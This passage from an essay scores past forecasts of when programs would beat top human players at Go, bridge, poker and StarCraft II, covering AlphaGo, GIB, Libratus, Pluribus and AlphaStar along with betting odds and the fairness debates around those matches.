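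Coulom made his forecast during this slowdown, telling Wired in May 2014 that a program might need about ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap, and adding that he didn't like making predictions. A date of 2024 implies progress of 0.4 stones a year, half the average rate since 2008. The forecast was eight years too late, for a wait ratio of 5. Schaeffer and colleagues, writing two months later, also noted that progress had slowed. They expected programs to match the best players "eventually" and gave no date.

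A less formal poll of computer scientists took place in June 2012, at a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary attended by many Turing Award winners. Ken Thompson, who co-designed the chess machine Belle, first warned the audience that people had been too optimistic about chess. The moderator then asked for a show of hands on Go, counting down from long waits to short ones. Only one person chose less than ten years, which was correct. The rest of the poll can't be scored, because many people didn't vote and a hand raised at "ten years" could have meant either "within ten" or "about ten".

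### Deep networks

In December 2014, seven months after Coulom's estimate, Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver described a different approach, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. They used a 12-layer neural network that chose moves by recognising patterns. A *neural network* is a large formula with adjustable weights, which training sets from examples, in this case moves that people had played. The network beat the older program GNU Go in 97% of games and played about as well as a strong tree-search program that simulated a million positions for each move.

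AlphaGo, which Silver and Huang helped to build, combined networks of this kind with Monte Carlo tree search. One network suggested plausible moves, so the search could ignore most of the others. A second network estimated the chance of winning from a given position, supplementing the random games. It gave Go programs roughly what chess programs had always had, a fairly reliable way to evaluate a position. DeepMind first trained the system on millions of moves from human games and then improved it through self-play.

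In *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China*, a member of the Go forum Life in 19x19 estimated how much each change had strengthened Go programs. By this account, Monte Carlo tree search immediately added five stones, taking programs from 7-kyu to 2-kyu, and later refinements added six more. Deep learning added four stones, then five more as the methods improved. These figures are one player's guess, but they suggest that deep learning improved programs nearly as much as the earlier method had, in less than half the time.

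In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, in all five games of a formal match. DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016, when it published the details and said that AlphaGo would play Lee in March.

### Six weeks of forecasts

Lee expected to win the match 5–0, or 4–1 at worst. The day before the first game, after hearing more about how AlphaGo worked, he told reporters that he still expected to win, but that the margin might not be so large.

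In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Toby Manning, who had refereed the match against Fan, said he had expected Fan to win. Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance in the March match. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had won the man-machine title in checkers, said "I would put my money on the human", though he thought a program could beat the top players within a year or two. Silver said his team would be very disappointed to lose.

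Amateurs were more confident in Lee. In a poll from January 2016, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), 71% of voters expected Lee to win, including a quarter who expected him to win every game, and 20% chose AlphaGo. Twelve of the 113 votes were for the correct score of 4–1 to AlphaGo, but Uberdude (2016), a forum member, counted seven just after the match, so some of the twelve may have been cast later.

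Crowds on forecasting sites did better. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), which attracted 571 forecasters in all, stood at 65% for AlphaGo on 8 March, the day before play began. A similar question on Metaculus stood at 64%. The Good Judgment Open forecast closed at 98%, but that figure deserves little credit because AlphaGo had already won two games. No bookmaker's odds from before the match have been traced.

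The forecasts that gave probabilities can be compared by their squared gaps:

| Forecaster | Chance that AlphaGo wins | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open crowd, 8 March | 65% | 0.12 |
| Metaculus crowd, before the match | 64% | 0.13 |
| Hajin Lee, January | 50% | 0.25 |
| A Good Judgment Open user who gave Lee a 65–75% chance of winning 5–0 | At most 25–35% | At least 0.42–0.56 |

Both crowds beat a flat 50%, while Lee Sedol and most of the forum's voters picked the wrong winner.

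The crowds had been less accurate before the Fan result became public. Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened to forecasts on 22 December 2015, two months after that match. The crowd's final forecast was 90%, but its score over the whole time the question was open was slightly worse than a constant 50% forecast would have earned. The crowd's forecast must therefore have been below 50% for part of that time, most likely before 27 January.

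AlphaGo won the first three games against Lee, on 9, 10 and 12 March. Lee won the fourth on 13 March, and AlphaGo won the last two days later. By then some forecasters had moved too far the other way. After two games, Metaculus gave Lee only a 25% chance of winning any of the remaining three, in *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*

### Why strong players misjudged AlphaGo

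When AlphaGo played Lee, the best evidence of its strength was its games against Fan, which were five months old. Strong players studied those games closely and reasonably concluded that Lee played better than AlphaGo had. Lee said that AlphaGo had been slightly below his level in October and had not had enough time to improve. He knew how long a professional needs to get a little stronger, but AlphaGo could play far more games against itself in a few months than a person plays in a lifetime.

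Schaeffer reasoned from earlier programs. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who had learned quickly but lacked experience, which had mattered a lot in chess and checkers. He also pointed out that Deep Blue defeated Kasparov eight years after its predecessors began to beat grandmasters regularly. AlphaGo beat Lee five months after it beat Fan.

There was some public evidence of how fast AlphaGo was improving. On 30 January a member of the same Go forum wrote that it had apparently been at about the level of a British 3-dan amateur in February 2015 and had reached about 9-dan by October. The writer pointed out that nobody outside DeepMind knew whether progress would continue at that rate, speed up or level off. Uberdude, who had predicted 5–0 or 4–1 for Lee, said afterwards that his forecast had been very uncertain because he didn't know how much AlphaGo had improved since October.

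The Fan games may also have made AlphaGo look weaker than it already was in October. A 5–0 score sets no upper limit on the winner's Elo rating, so players had to judge AlphaGo's strength from its moves. Programs of this type maximise their chance of winning, not the size of the win, so when ahead they will give up points for safety. A professional could easily mistake such moves for a lack of ability. Manning noticed that AlphaGo played calmly and seemed less aggressive than a person might have been.

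The forecasting crowds also had evidence that required no knowledge of Go. DeepMind, which knew how strong its current program was, had agreed to a public match with a $1 million prize. Silver admitted that the team had "a lot of reputation riding on this bet".

### Did AlphaGo come a decade early?

People often say AlphaGo arrived ten years earlier than expected. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on the methods behind it, says that experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away. Manning recalled a general feeling that professional level would take "another 10 years or so". At a news conference reported in Science News' *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said many researchers had expected to wait another five or ten years. All three accounts came after AlphaGo beat Fan, and two are from people involved in the matches.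 Coulom's estimate is better evidence because he made it beforehand and knew the programs well.

| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Outcome | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | Perhaps 100 years or more | 2016; at least 81 years too late | At least 5.3 |
| Foresight Exchange | 1997 | 60% chance before 2020 | Happened; squared gap 0.16 | – |
| Tromp | 1997 | No program beats him before 2011 | Right | – |
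| Cook | 1997 | A program beats Tromp before 2011 | 2012; about 1 year too soon | 0.87 |
| Levy | From about 1994 | About 2035 | 2016; 19 years too late | About 1.9 |
| Hsu | 2007 | Within 10 years | Right | 1.1 |
| Coulom | 2014 | About 10 years | 2016; 8 years too late | 5 |

Hsu could expect success by 2017 without knowing anything about deep learning because he assumed a large project with special hardware. Most Go programs of the time came from small teams with modest computers, and people who extrapolated from those programs were assuming that this would continue. Cook and Tromp had thought $5,000 a reasonable limit for the hardware in their match. In October 2015 AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, according to Wikipedia, and *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) notes that it used much more hardware and data than its predecessors. Fifteen of its developers,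 a fraction of the people who had worked on it, took the stage in Seoul after the match. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that the computing for a later version, AlphaGo Zero, cost roughly $10–30 million in total.

Hardware during play explains only part of the jump, though. The version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines won 77% of its games against the single-computer version, a lead of about 210 Elo points. The larger version won all 500 of its games against other Go programs, so the single-computer version was probably well ahead of them too. AlphaGo also needed less computing power than Hsu expected. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) estimates that it used about 75 times as many processors as Deep Blue, each about 100 times better. The combined factor of 7,500 is less than 1% of the factor of a million that Hsu expected, although ordinary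 processors and custom chess chips are hard to compare.

AlphaGo was about eight years early by Coulom's estimate, one to three years early by the straight-line forecasts, and on time by Hsu's. The straight-line forecasts may overstate how fast the older methods would have improved, because progress had slowed by 2014 and tree search alone might have taken longer to gain the last four stones. But people called AlphaGo "a decade early" mostly because they had become pessimistic after two slow years, and few of them had considered what a well-funded laboratory could do.

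## Bridge and poker: wagers and odds

Bridge and poker players see only some of the cards, unlike players of chess, shogi and Go, who see the whole position, so searching ahead from the current position is not enough to find a good move. Money also features more in the forecasts for these games. A bridge champion offered £1 million to anyone whose program could beat him, and betting sites quoted odds on a poker match.

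### What hidden cards change

A chess program can ignore how the players reached a position. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a small game to show why this fails when information is hidden. A coin lands heads or tails, and only the first player sees it. That player can sell the coin or play on. On average, selling earns 50 cents after heads and loses 50 cents after tails. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses how the coin landed, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong.

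If the second player always guesses heads, the first player can sell after heads and play on after tails, for an average gain of 75 cents. If the second player always guesses tails, the opposite policy earns an average of 25 cents. The second player's best plan is to guess heads a quarter of the time, which holds the first player to an average of zero. If the two selling prices are swapped, the best plan is to guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the guessing part of the game hasn't changed. The best plan for guessing therefore depends on an option the first player has already turned down.

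A program must also account for what its opponent believes. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Tuomas Sandholm*, Sandholm said that a player with a bad hand is better off if the opponent thinks it is a good one. A hand's value can therefore depend on what the betting has revealed.

### Zia Mahmood's million pounds

Bridge is a game for two pairs of partners. In the auction, the players bid to set a contract, a commitment to win a certain number of tricks. Partners also use their bids to share information about their cards, but the opponents hear the bids too. One player, the declarer, then plays both their own cards and their partner's exposed hand against two defenders.

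Zia Mahmood of Pakistan, whom many considered the best player in the world, offered £1 million of his own money for a program that could beat him. Later accounts put the offer in the early 1990s, but *Can computers play bridge?*, a column by Wignail in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, discussed it on 30 May 1989. The terms varied. Tech Monitor reported that the program had to beat Mahmood and his partner. According to the encyclopedia article *Computer bridge*, he bet the same sum in his 1992 book that no computer would beat a team of four he chose.

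The offer looked safe. The columnist thought the challenge was very unlikely ever to take place, and in 1994 Bob Hamman, a seven-time world champion, said of bridge programs, "They would have to improve to be hopeless." Mahmood nevertheless withdrew the bet in 1996. The Spectator's *Bridge* (2017) explains that programs were already exceeding expectations and nobody knew how fast they would improve. *Computer bridge* links the withdrawal to tests in which GIB, a program by the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg, played some hands like an expert. Both accounts were written after the fact. GIB did not appear publicly until 1998, so Mahmood could only have been reacting to early versions in 1996.

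Mahmood had good reason to withdraw even if he expected to win. *GIB* (Ginsberg, 2011), written in 2001, gives figures that allow a rough estimate of the risk. The strongest players were about 0.5 International Match Points (IMPs) a deal better than an expert and 2 IMPs better than an average club player, while luck produced a standard deviation of about 5.5 IMPs a deal. On those figures, a program of club standard would have had about a 0.2% chance of beating the best players over 64 deals, and one of expert standard about 23%. With £1 million at stake, the expected cost of a match would have been about £2,000 against the club-standard program and £230,000 against the expert one. He stood to win nothing in return under the terms that Tech Monitor reported.

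### GIB and the forecast for 2003

To choose a card, GIB dealt the unseen cards at random, usually 50 times, in ways consistent with the bidding and play so far. It solved each deal as if all four hands were face up and chose the card that did best on average. This made it strong, but the method had a systematic fault. Suppose one plan requires guessing later which defender holds the queen of spades, while another makes the contract wherever the queen is. GIB solved every sample deal with the queen face up, so the later guess always succeeded and the two plans were rated equally. Ginsberg later changed GIB to look for a single plan that worked across many possible deals.

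In 1998 GIB won the computer world championship and entered a contest at the human world championships. The contest set twelve difficult declarer problems, and the field included some of the world's best players. GIB led at the halfway point and finished twelfth. It also lost a 14-deal match to Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg by 6.4 IMPs. That margin means little, because luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 20 IMPs. Establishing a real difference of 0.5 IMPs a deal would take nearly 500 deals.

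In 1997 Chip Martel, a computer scientist and world champion bridge player, predicted that GIB would be the best player in the world in about 2003. Ginsberg wrote in 2001 that the work seemed "roughly on schedule". He admitted, however, that GIB's bidding, which relied on about 3,000 rules, was not yet at expert level and got much worse in unfamiliar situations.

No program, including GIB, is known to have beaten a top team at the full game by December 2026. According to *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024), no known program consistently outperformed top players, and *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* (2025) reports little progress in more than 25 years. In September 2026, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) still tested new bridge programs against WBridge5, which first won the computer championship in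 2005. One of the paper's five training runs produced a program that bid far too high and lost more than 5,000 points a deal.

The best-known claim to the contrary concerns NooK, a program from the French company NukkAI that outscored eight world champions in Paris in March 2022. According to Slashdot's *AI Beats Eight World Champions at Bridge*, the champions played 800 deals as declarer, with no auction, against other programs. NooK also played only as declarer, so the event tested neither bidding nor defence. Brown objected that the event left out the hardest part of the game and that adaptable people are much harder opponents than a fixed program. He wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2022) that bridge "remains an unsolved challenge for A.I."

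Martel's forecast is therefore at least 23 years too early. Mahmood's original confidence has been justified for 37 years, and he withdrew the bet at least 30 years before he needed to. But if the £1 million prize had remained on offer, it might have attracted more programmers, and bridge has received far less effort than Go or poker. Hidden information alone no longer explains the delay. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that a program beat a four-time world champion at Stratego, a board game with concealed pieces, by 15 games to one with four draws. But Stratego players have no partner to exchange signals with, and exchanging signals is much of the difficulty in bridge.

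### How poker programs learn from regret

Most of the progress in poker came from *counterfactual regret minimization*, a method that researchers at the University of Alberta introduced in 2007. The program starts with an arbitrary strategy and plays against itself. For each situation, defined by everything a player knows, it calculates how much better or worse each action would have done than its current strategy. This difference is the action's *regret*. The program adds up each action's regrets over many rounds and chooses actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring any with a negative total.

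Suppose a player divides its choices equally among folding, calling and raising, and that these would earn −1, 1 and 3 chips. The mixture earns 1, so the regrets are −2, 0 and 2, and in the next round the player always raises. The opponent is learning too and adjusts, so that the same actions would now earn −1, 2 and −1. Raising earned −1, which makes the new regrets 0, 3 and 0 and the totals −2, 3 and 2. The player will now call three fifths of the time and raise two fifths. In symbols, the total regret for action *a* in situation *I* after *T* rounds is

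R(I, a) = Σ w(I) [ v(I, a) − v(I) ],

summed over the rounds. Here v(I, a) is the value of the action, v(I) is the value of the current strategy, and w(I) is the chance that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to the situation if the player tried to reach it. That "if" makes the regret counterfactual.

The strategy changes from round to round, but in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average over all rounds approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. If the players alternate positions, someone who plays an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. The upper limit on the error halves each time the number of rounds quadruples, so more computing reliably produces a better strategy. The program needs no records of human games.

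This also gives programmers a way to measure progress without human opponents. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much worse it does than an equilibrium strategy against an opponent who knows it and responds perfectly. Programmers have essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed and there are about 10^13 decision points. The no-limit game, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips, has 10^161 decision points. Programs for it first solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes.

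The simplification left large weaknesses. Researchers measure poker results in thousandths of a *big blind*, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports tests of Hyperborean, a strong program of 2014, against an automated opponent designed to find weaknesses. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths a hand, and Hyperborean lost between 721 and 4,675, depending on which actions the opponent could use.

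### Claudico, 2015

In the mid-1990s the professional Howard Lederer said he would expect to beat any existing poker program after five minutes of play. Programs improved first at limit hold'em. Two professionals narrowly beat the program Polaris in 2007, according to the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine*. An improved version beat a team of professionals the next year, according to *DeepStack* (2017).

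The first no-limit match took place at a Pittsburgh casino in April and May 2015. Claudico, which Sandholm, Brown and Sam Ganzfried had built at Carnegie Mellon University, played 20,000 hands against each of four leading specialists. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers paired the professionals and gave each pair the same deals with the hands reversed, so that one received the cards that Claudico held against the other (Ganzfried, 2015, *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*).

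The professionals finished $732,713 ahead in play money, or 92 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Carnegie Mellon called the result a statistical tie. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* describes it as on the very edge of statistical significance, so the professionals were probably the better players.

One of them, Jason Les, said the advances over the program's predecessor "in just eight months were huge". Spice and Watts (2015), in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*, inferred from this that the program might need only another year to become clearly better than the professionals. Their estimate was about eight months too early, a wait ratio of roughly 0.6. Sandholm expected success "soon" but gave no date. No earlier dated forecast for no-limit poker by a researcher has been found, apart from a question about the World Series of Poker in the 2016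 survey of machine-learning researchers.

### Libratus, 2017

Sandholm and Brown returned in January 2017 with a new program, Libratus, for a match of 120,000 hands against Les and three other specialists. According to *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017), betting sites offered odds of between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against the program, which implies a 17% to 20% chance of winning. Sandholm later recalled thinking that it had about a 50% chance. Before play began, the casino's general manager said that the odds "may favor the computer", but he was quoted in *Upping the Ante*, a Carnegie Mellon University press release for his own event.

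Les was more cautious than the bettors. "I don't know what to expect", he said, comparing Libratus to someone who had practised for years in Antarctica and was only now starting to play others. Jimmy Chou admitted during the match that he and his colleagues had underestimated the program, and Daniel McAulay said afterwards that it was tougher than he had expected.

Libratus won by $1,766,250, or 147 thousandths of a big blind a hand. Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, give a p-value of 0.0002, so luck alone would produce such a result about once in 5,000 matches. If luck mattered about as much in the Claudico match, the humans' lead was 1.8 to 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

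The professionals' experience against Claudico misled them because Libratus lacked some of Claudico's main weaknesses. When Claudico recalculated its strategy late in a hand, the calculation assumed that the opponent had played exactly as the original strategy predicted. Brown and Sandholm show that this can fail badly even in the coin game, where it can lead the second player to always guess heads. Libratus's method allowed for an opponent who had deliberately played differently, and ensured that the new strategy was no easier to exploit than the old one. When an opponent made an unusual bet, Libratus calculated a response to that exact amount instead of treating it as the nearest size it had already analyzed.

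Libratus also changed during the match. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, it identified the weaknesses the professionals had exploited each day and repaired the top three overnight. Chou complained in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017) that "the weakness disappears the next day". Libratus won 93 thousandths of a big blind per hand in the first nine days and 185 afterwards. The increase fits Chou's account, although a difference of that size could easily be luck.

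The betting odds responded to the results. Sandholm said that betting sites still gave Libratus only an even chance after it had won on each of the first three days. He took this as evidence that people are overconfident in other people, but the odds may have been reasonable. Card Player reported that Libratus led by about 150,000 chips after two days and nearly 9,000 hands. Suppose a bettor thought the program was either as weak as Claudico or as strong as the final result suggested. The early lead was nearly five times as likely if the program was strong. A bettor who started from the original odds would therefore raise the chance that it was strong to about 50%.

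### Pluribus, 2019

Libratus played one opponent at a time, but most poker games have more players. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, used the same kind of self-play and still did well at six-player no-limit hold'em. During play it ran on only two processors, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*.

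In one test Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. In another, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it. The developers used a statistical method that removes much of the luck from the results, so they needed fewer hands than in the earlier matches.

| Match | Hands | Winner's margin per hand, in thousandths of a big blind | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
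| Claudico against four specialists, 2015 | 80,000 | Humans by 92 | Just short |
| Libratus against four specialists, 2017 | 120,000 | Program by 147 | p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus against five professionals at a time, 2019 | 10,000 | Program by 48 | p = 0.028, one-sided |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional, 2019 | 10,000 | Program by 32 | p = 0.014, one-sided |

The first Pluribus test is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Pluribus led by 1.9 standard errors, about the same as the professionals' lead over Claudico in 2015. The developers counted Pluribus's result as significant because they used a one-sided test, which checks only for whether the program was better. By the same standard, the professionals' win over Claudico would probably have been significant too. The second test makes the case for Pluribus considerably stronger.

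### What the money shows

Odds turn a vague opinion into a probability that can be scored, and they show how that opinion changes as evidence arrives, but they aren't necessarily accurate. The squared gap between forecast and result was 0.64 to 0.69 for the betting sites on Libratus, against 0.12 for the unpaid crowd on Good Judgment Open before the AlphaGo match. One match for each group is too little evidence to show that unpaid forecasters are better, but the poker bettors made a large error even though they stood to lose money.

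The poker betting market may also have been very small. Spice got the odds from Sandholm and didn't name the betting sites or say how much people staked. If the sums were small, a few poker fans backing their favourites could have set the odds, and someone who knew better would have had little to gain by betting against them.

The professionals' earnings are even weaker evidence of what they expected. They shared $200,000 according to their results and risked none of their own money, and Les had no side bets. The payments gave them a reason to play well but did not commit them to a forecast. Mahmood risked his own money, but he named no deadline and could withdraw whenever the risk became uncomfortable. His offer was also good publicity while the programs were weak. David Levy's chess bets are better evidence because they had deadlines and opponents who stood to lose money too.

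| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmood | 1989 | No program will beat him and his partner | No known win by December 2026 | Right so far |
| Martel | 1997 | GIB is the world's best bridge player in about 2003 | Open; at least 23 years too soon | Wait ratio at most 0.21 |
| Ginsberg | 2001 | Roughly on schedule for 2003 | Open; at least 23 years too soon | Wait ratio at most 0.08 |
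| Spice and Watts | 2015 | Program clearly better at no-limit poker in about a year | January 2017; 8 months too soon | Wait ratio 0.6 |
| Betting sites | 2017 | 17–20% chance that Libratus wins | Won | Squared gap 0.64–0.69 |
| Sandholm, as he later recalled | 2017 | About 50% | Won | Squared gap 0.25 |
| Sandholm and Brown | 2017 | Their line of research reaches all hidden-information games in 10–15 years | Due 2027–2032 | Not yet scorable |

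## StarCraft II, Dota 2 and League of Legends

StarCraft II, Dota 2 and League of Legends are played in real time, so opponents can keep acting while a program calculates. Poker players take turns, so the others had to wait for Pluribus to finish its calculations. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. In Dota 2 and League of Legends, two teams of five compete, and each player usually controls one character.

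A game of StarCraft II lasts about ten minutes and requires thousands of actions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a program has about 10^26 possible choices at each step, because it can give any combination of its units hundreds of kinds of orders. A Go player has about 250 choices per move. StarCraft players also see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they must send scouts to find out what the opponent is building.

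These games also test how quickly players can carry out their decisions. Top StarCraft players make several hundred *actions per minute* (APM), while programs can make tens of thousands, according to MIT Technology Review's *StarCraft Pros Are Ready to Battle AI*. A program that fast can control every soldier in a battle separately. Whether a program's win counts as beating humans therefore depends on the *fairness conditions*, the rules about how fast the program may act, what it may see and which parts of the game are in play. Vinyals and colleagues, who built the strongest StarCraft program, acknowledge that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" for such matches.

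### What players and researchers expected

During AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol in March 2016, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said StarCraft might be one of the company's next tests. Lim Yo-hwan, a retired star known as BoxeR, replied that it would be "a mistake to think artificial intelligence could beat humans in StarCraft". He argued that StarCraft depends much more than Go on adapting strategy to the situation, so AI "cannot catch up". Kotaku Australia reported that another retired champion, Lee Young-ho, had expressed milder doubts a few days earlier. Kim Kyung-joong, a computer scientist at Sejong University in Seoul whose team had written a StarCraft program, thought AI was several years away from beating the best humans (Tyson, 2016, *Starcraft AI needs several more years work to beat best humans*).

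Experts had good reason to doubt the programs of the time. David Churchill of Memorial University of Newfoundland, who ran a yearly competition for StarCraft programs, told MIT Technology Review in spring 2017 that the programs played at a "low amateur" level and had never beaten a proficient human player. He estimated that a program would beat a leading professional in five to ten years. Later that year, in WIRED's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* (2017), he guessed five years. Both times he warned that Go experts had given similar estimates just before AlphaGo appeared.

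MIT Technology Review also asked two leading players. Byun Hyun Woo, the 2016 StarCraft II world champion, then 24, did not think AI could beat a professional, "at least not in my lifetime". Lee Jaedong, who had recently retired, was less sure, because programs never tire and move much faster than people. Lee wanted to cap the program's speed at a high human level, but Byun thought any limit would defeat the purpose of the contest.

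In February 2017, Kim gave the Korea Times a technical reason for caution (Yoon, *AI to take humans in StarCraft*). He said StarCraft programs could not use highly complicated neural networks because the game was too fast. On 31 October, the former world champion Song Byung-gu beat four programs in a row at Kim's university, in 27 minutes of play. The programs were not limited to human speed (Tyson, 2017, *Humans still reign supreme in StarCraft gaming*).

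Song nevertheless made the most accurate of these forecasts. He said that few organisations were working on the problem. If Google, Facebook and others put more people on it, he said in Lee's *AI still has long way to go*, human players might start losing "in less than three to four years". Most of the other forecasters judged the existing programs, whereas Song considered what would happen if a large company took an interest. Hsu's forecast for Go had been accurate for much the same reason.

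Even the developers gave little sign that success was near. Oriol Vinyals, who led DeepMind's work, said in March 2018 that he did not know whether its StarCraft II program could beat the best players. When asked at a public event on 3 November whether people could play it that day, he said that it was "still a bit early in the research". The program beat its first professional less than six weeks later. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) includes both statements in a timeline of the project.

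### How AlphaStar learned

DeepMind's AlphaStar was a neural network that first learned to imitate people. The final version was trained to predict each action in 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. It then improved by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and adjusts itself to make winning more likely.

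Ordinary self-play works less well in StarCraft than in Go because strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that learns to beat its latest version may lose the ability to beat an older one. DeepMind therefore trained a *league* of programs with different roles. The main agents were trained to beat every other player, including saved copies of past players. Exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, which the main agents then had to fix.

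In about half of their games, the main agents met past players chosen by difficulty. If agent A beats past player B with probability P(A beats B), the chance of choosing B was proportional to

(1 − P(A beats B))^p,

where p is a positive number that sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With p = 1, an opponent that A beats half the time is five times as likely to come up as one it beats 90% of the time. An opponent that A always beats never comes up, so A wastes no games on it. The final league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

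Kim's technical objection was wrong. The trained network ran on a single high-end consumer graphics card and responded in about a tenth of a second. Most of the computing went into training, where response speed mattered much less.

### Ten wins and a loss

DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, 5–0 at StarCraft II on 12 December 2018, and Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0 a week later. DeepMind announced these first victories on 24 January 2019. COGconnected's *A Well-Trained AI Took on StarCraft II Pros* reports that TLO had been "extremely confident" before his match.

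Neither of AlphaStar's opponents, TLO and MaNa, was a reigning champion. StarCraft players choose one of three alien races with different units, and most professionals specialise in one. AlphaStar could play only as Protoss, against Protoss, on one map, so TLO had to play Protoss instead of his usual race. MaNa did specialise in Protoss, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* reports that he was apparently 13th in the 2018 world championship circuit.

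AlphaStar also had access to the details of every visible unit on the map at once, whereas a human player sees only a small part of the map in detail and must move a "camera" to look elsewhere. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live game on the day of the announcement.

That loss is weaker evidence than it looks. The camera version had trained for only seven days, about half as long as the programs that had beaten MaNa. In DeepMind's internal games, programs with that little training lost 94% of the time to the ones MaNa had faced in December. DeepMind reported in *AlphaStar* (2019) that the camera version was almost as strong as one trained alongside it without the restriction. MaNa won partly by repeating an attack that AlphaStar handled very badly, and he had already played five games against earlier versions. Korzekwa thought the camera and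 the short training were the more likely causes, but could not rule out that the earlier versions had the same weakness.

The argument about speed was harder to settle. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute over its ten wins, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, though rapid-fire keys inflated TLO's figure. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Korzekwa compared five-second bursts instead. In the second game, MaNa's fastest bursts came early, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar's came during battles, where each action mattered.

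| Peak speed over five seconds, in combat | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals, typical | 200–350 |
| Professionals, highest that Korzekwa thought plausible | 400–450 |
| Lowest peak by a winning professional | 215 |
| AlphaStar, lowest peak in a win over MaNa | Just under 500 |

The human figures come from 15 recorded games between professionals. Korzekwa judged by eye which actions belonged to a battle, so the figures are approximate, but the gap is large. He concluded that speed had substantially influenced the result and was probably the reason AlphaStar won. Five days after publishing its article, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

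### The 99.8% ranking

DeepMind tightened the conditions for its second test, whose results it published in October 2019. AlphaStar now had to use a camera, could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and played all three races. It played on the game's European server against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know when they were facing it.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active European players. Roughly 180 players in Europe alone still had higher ratings. AlphaStar's best rating was 6275, with Protoss. Vinyals and colleagues estimated TLO's rating at 6334 by applying the same method to his recent games. By their formula, the higher-rated player's chance of winning is about Φ(d/568), where d is the rating difference and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives TLO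 a 54% chance against AlphaStar's best version. AlphaStar had earlier beaten him 5–0, but under looser conditions and when he was playing an unfamiliar race.

AlphaStar never saw the screen, although accounts differ on this. In both tests it received a list of units and their properties, plus a coarse map. The camera limited the details in this list. For an enemy unit outside the camera's view, the list gave its owner, its position and how the game displayed it, but not its type. AlphaStar could give some orders only within the view, but it could select any set of its units anywhere on the map, which people find harder. TLO judged that it did not exploit such advantages and that playing it felt "very fair", although he was on the team and co-wrote the paper.

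Anonymous games also protected AlphaStar from opponents who might study it. Players who thought they had met it shared recordings in which it blocked the way out of its own base or stuck to a failing tactic. In DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* article (2019), MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against repeated play. Levy used repeated play to beat chess programs, and professionals use it to prepare for matches.

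### One result, several scores

No program is known to have beaten a StarCraft II champion in a formal match, the standard used for most of the other games. AlphaStar came closest at BlizzCon 2019, a fan convention run by the game's publisher, where it won most of a few informal demonstration games against the 2018 world champion, Joona Sotala, known as Serral. DeepMind never arranged a formal match against a champion. The case somewhat resembles shogi, where the association refused to put forward Habu, but in StarCraft II the program's owner stopped first.

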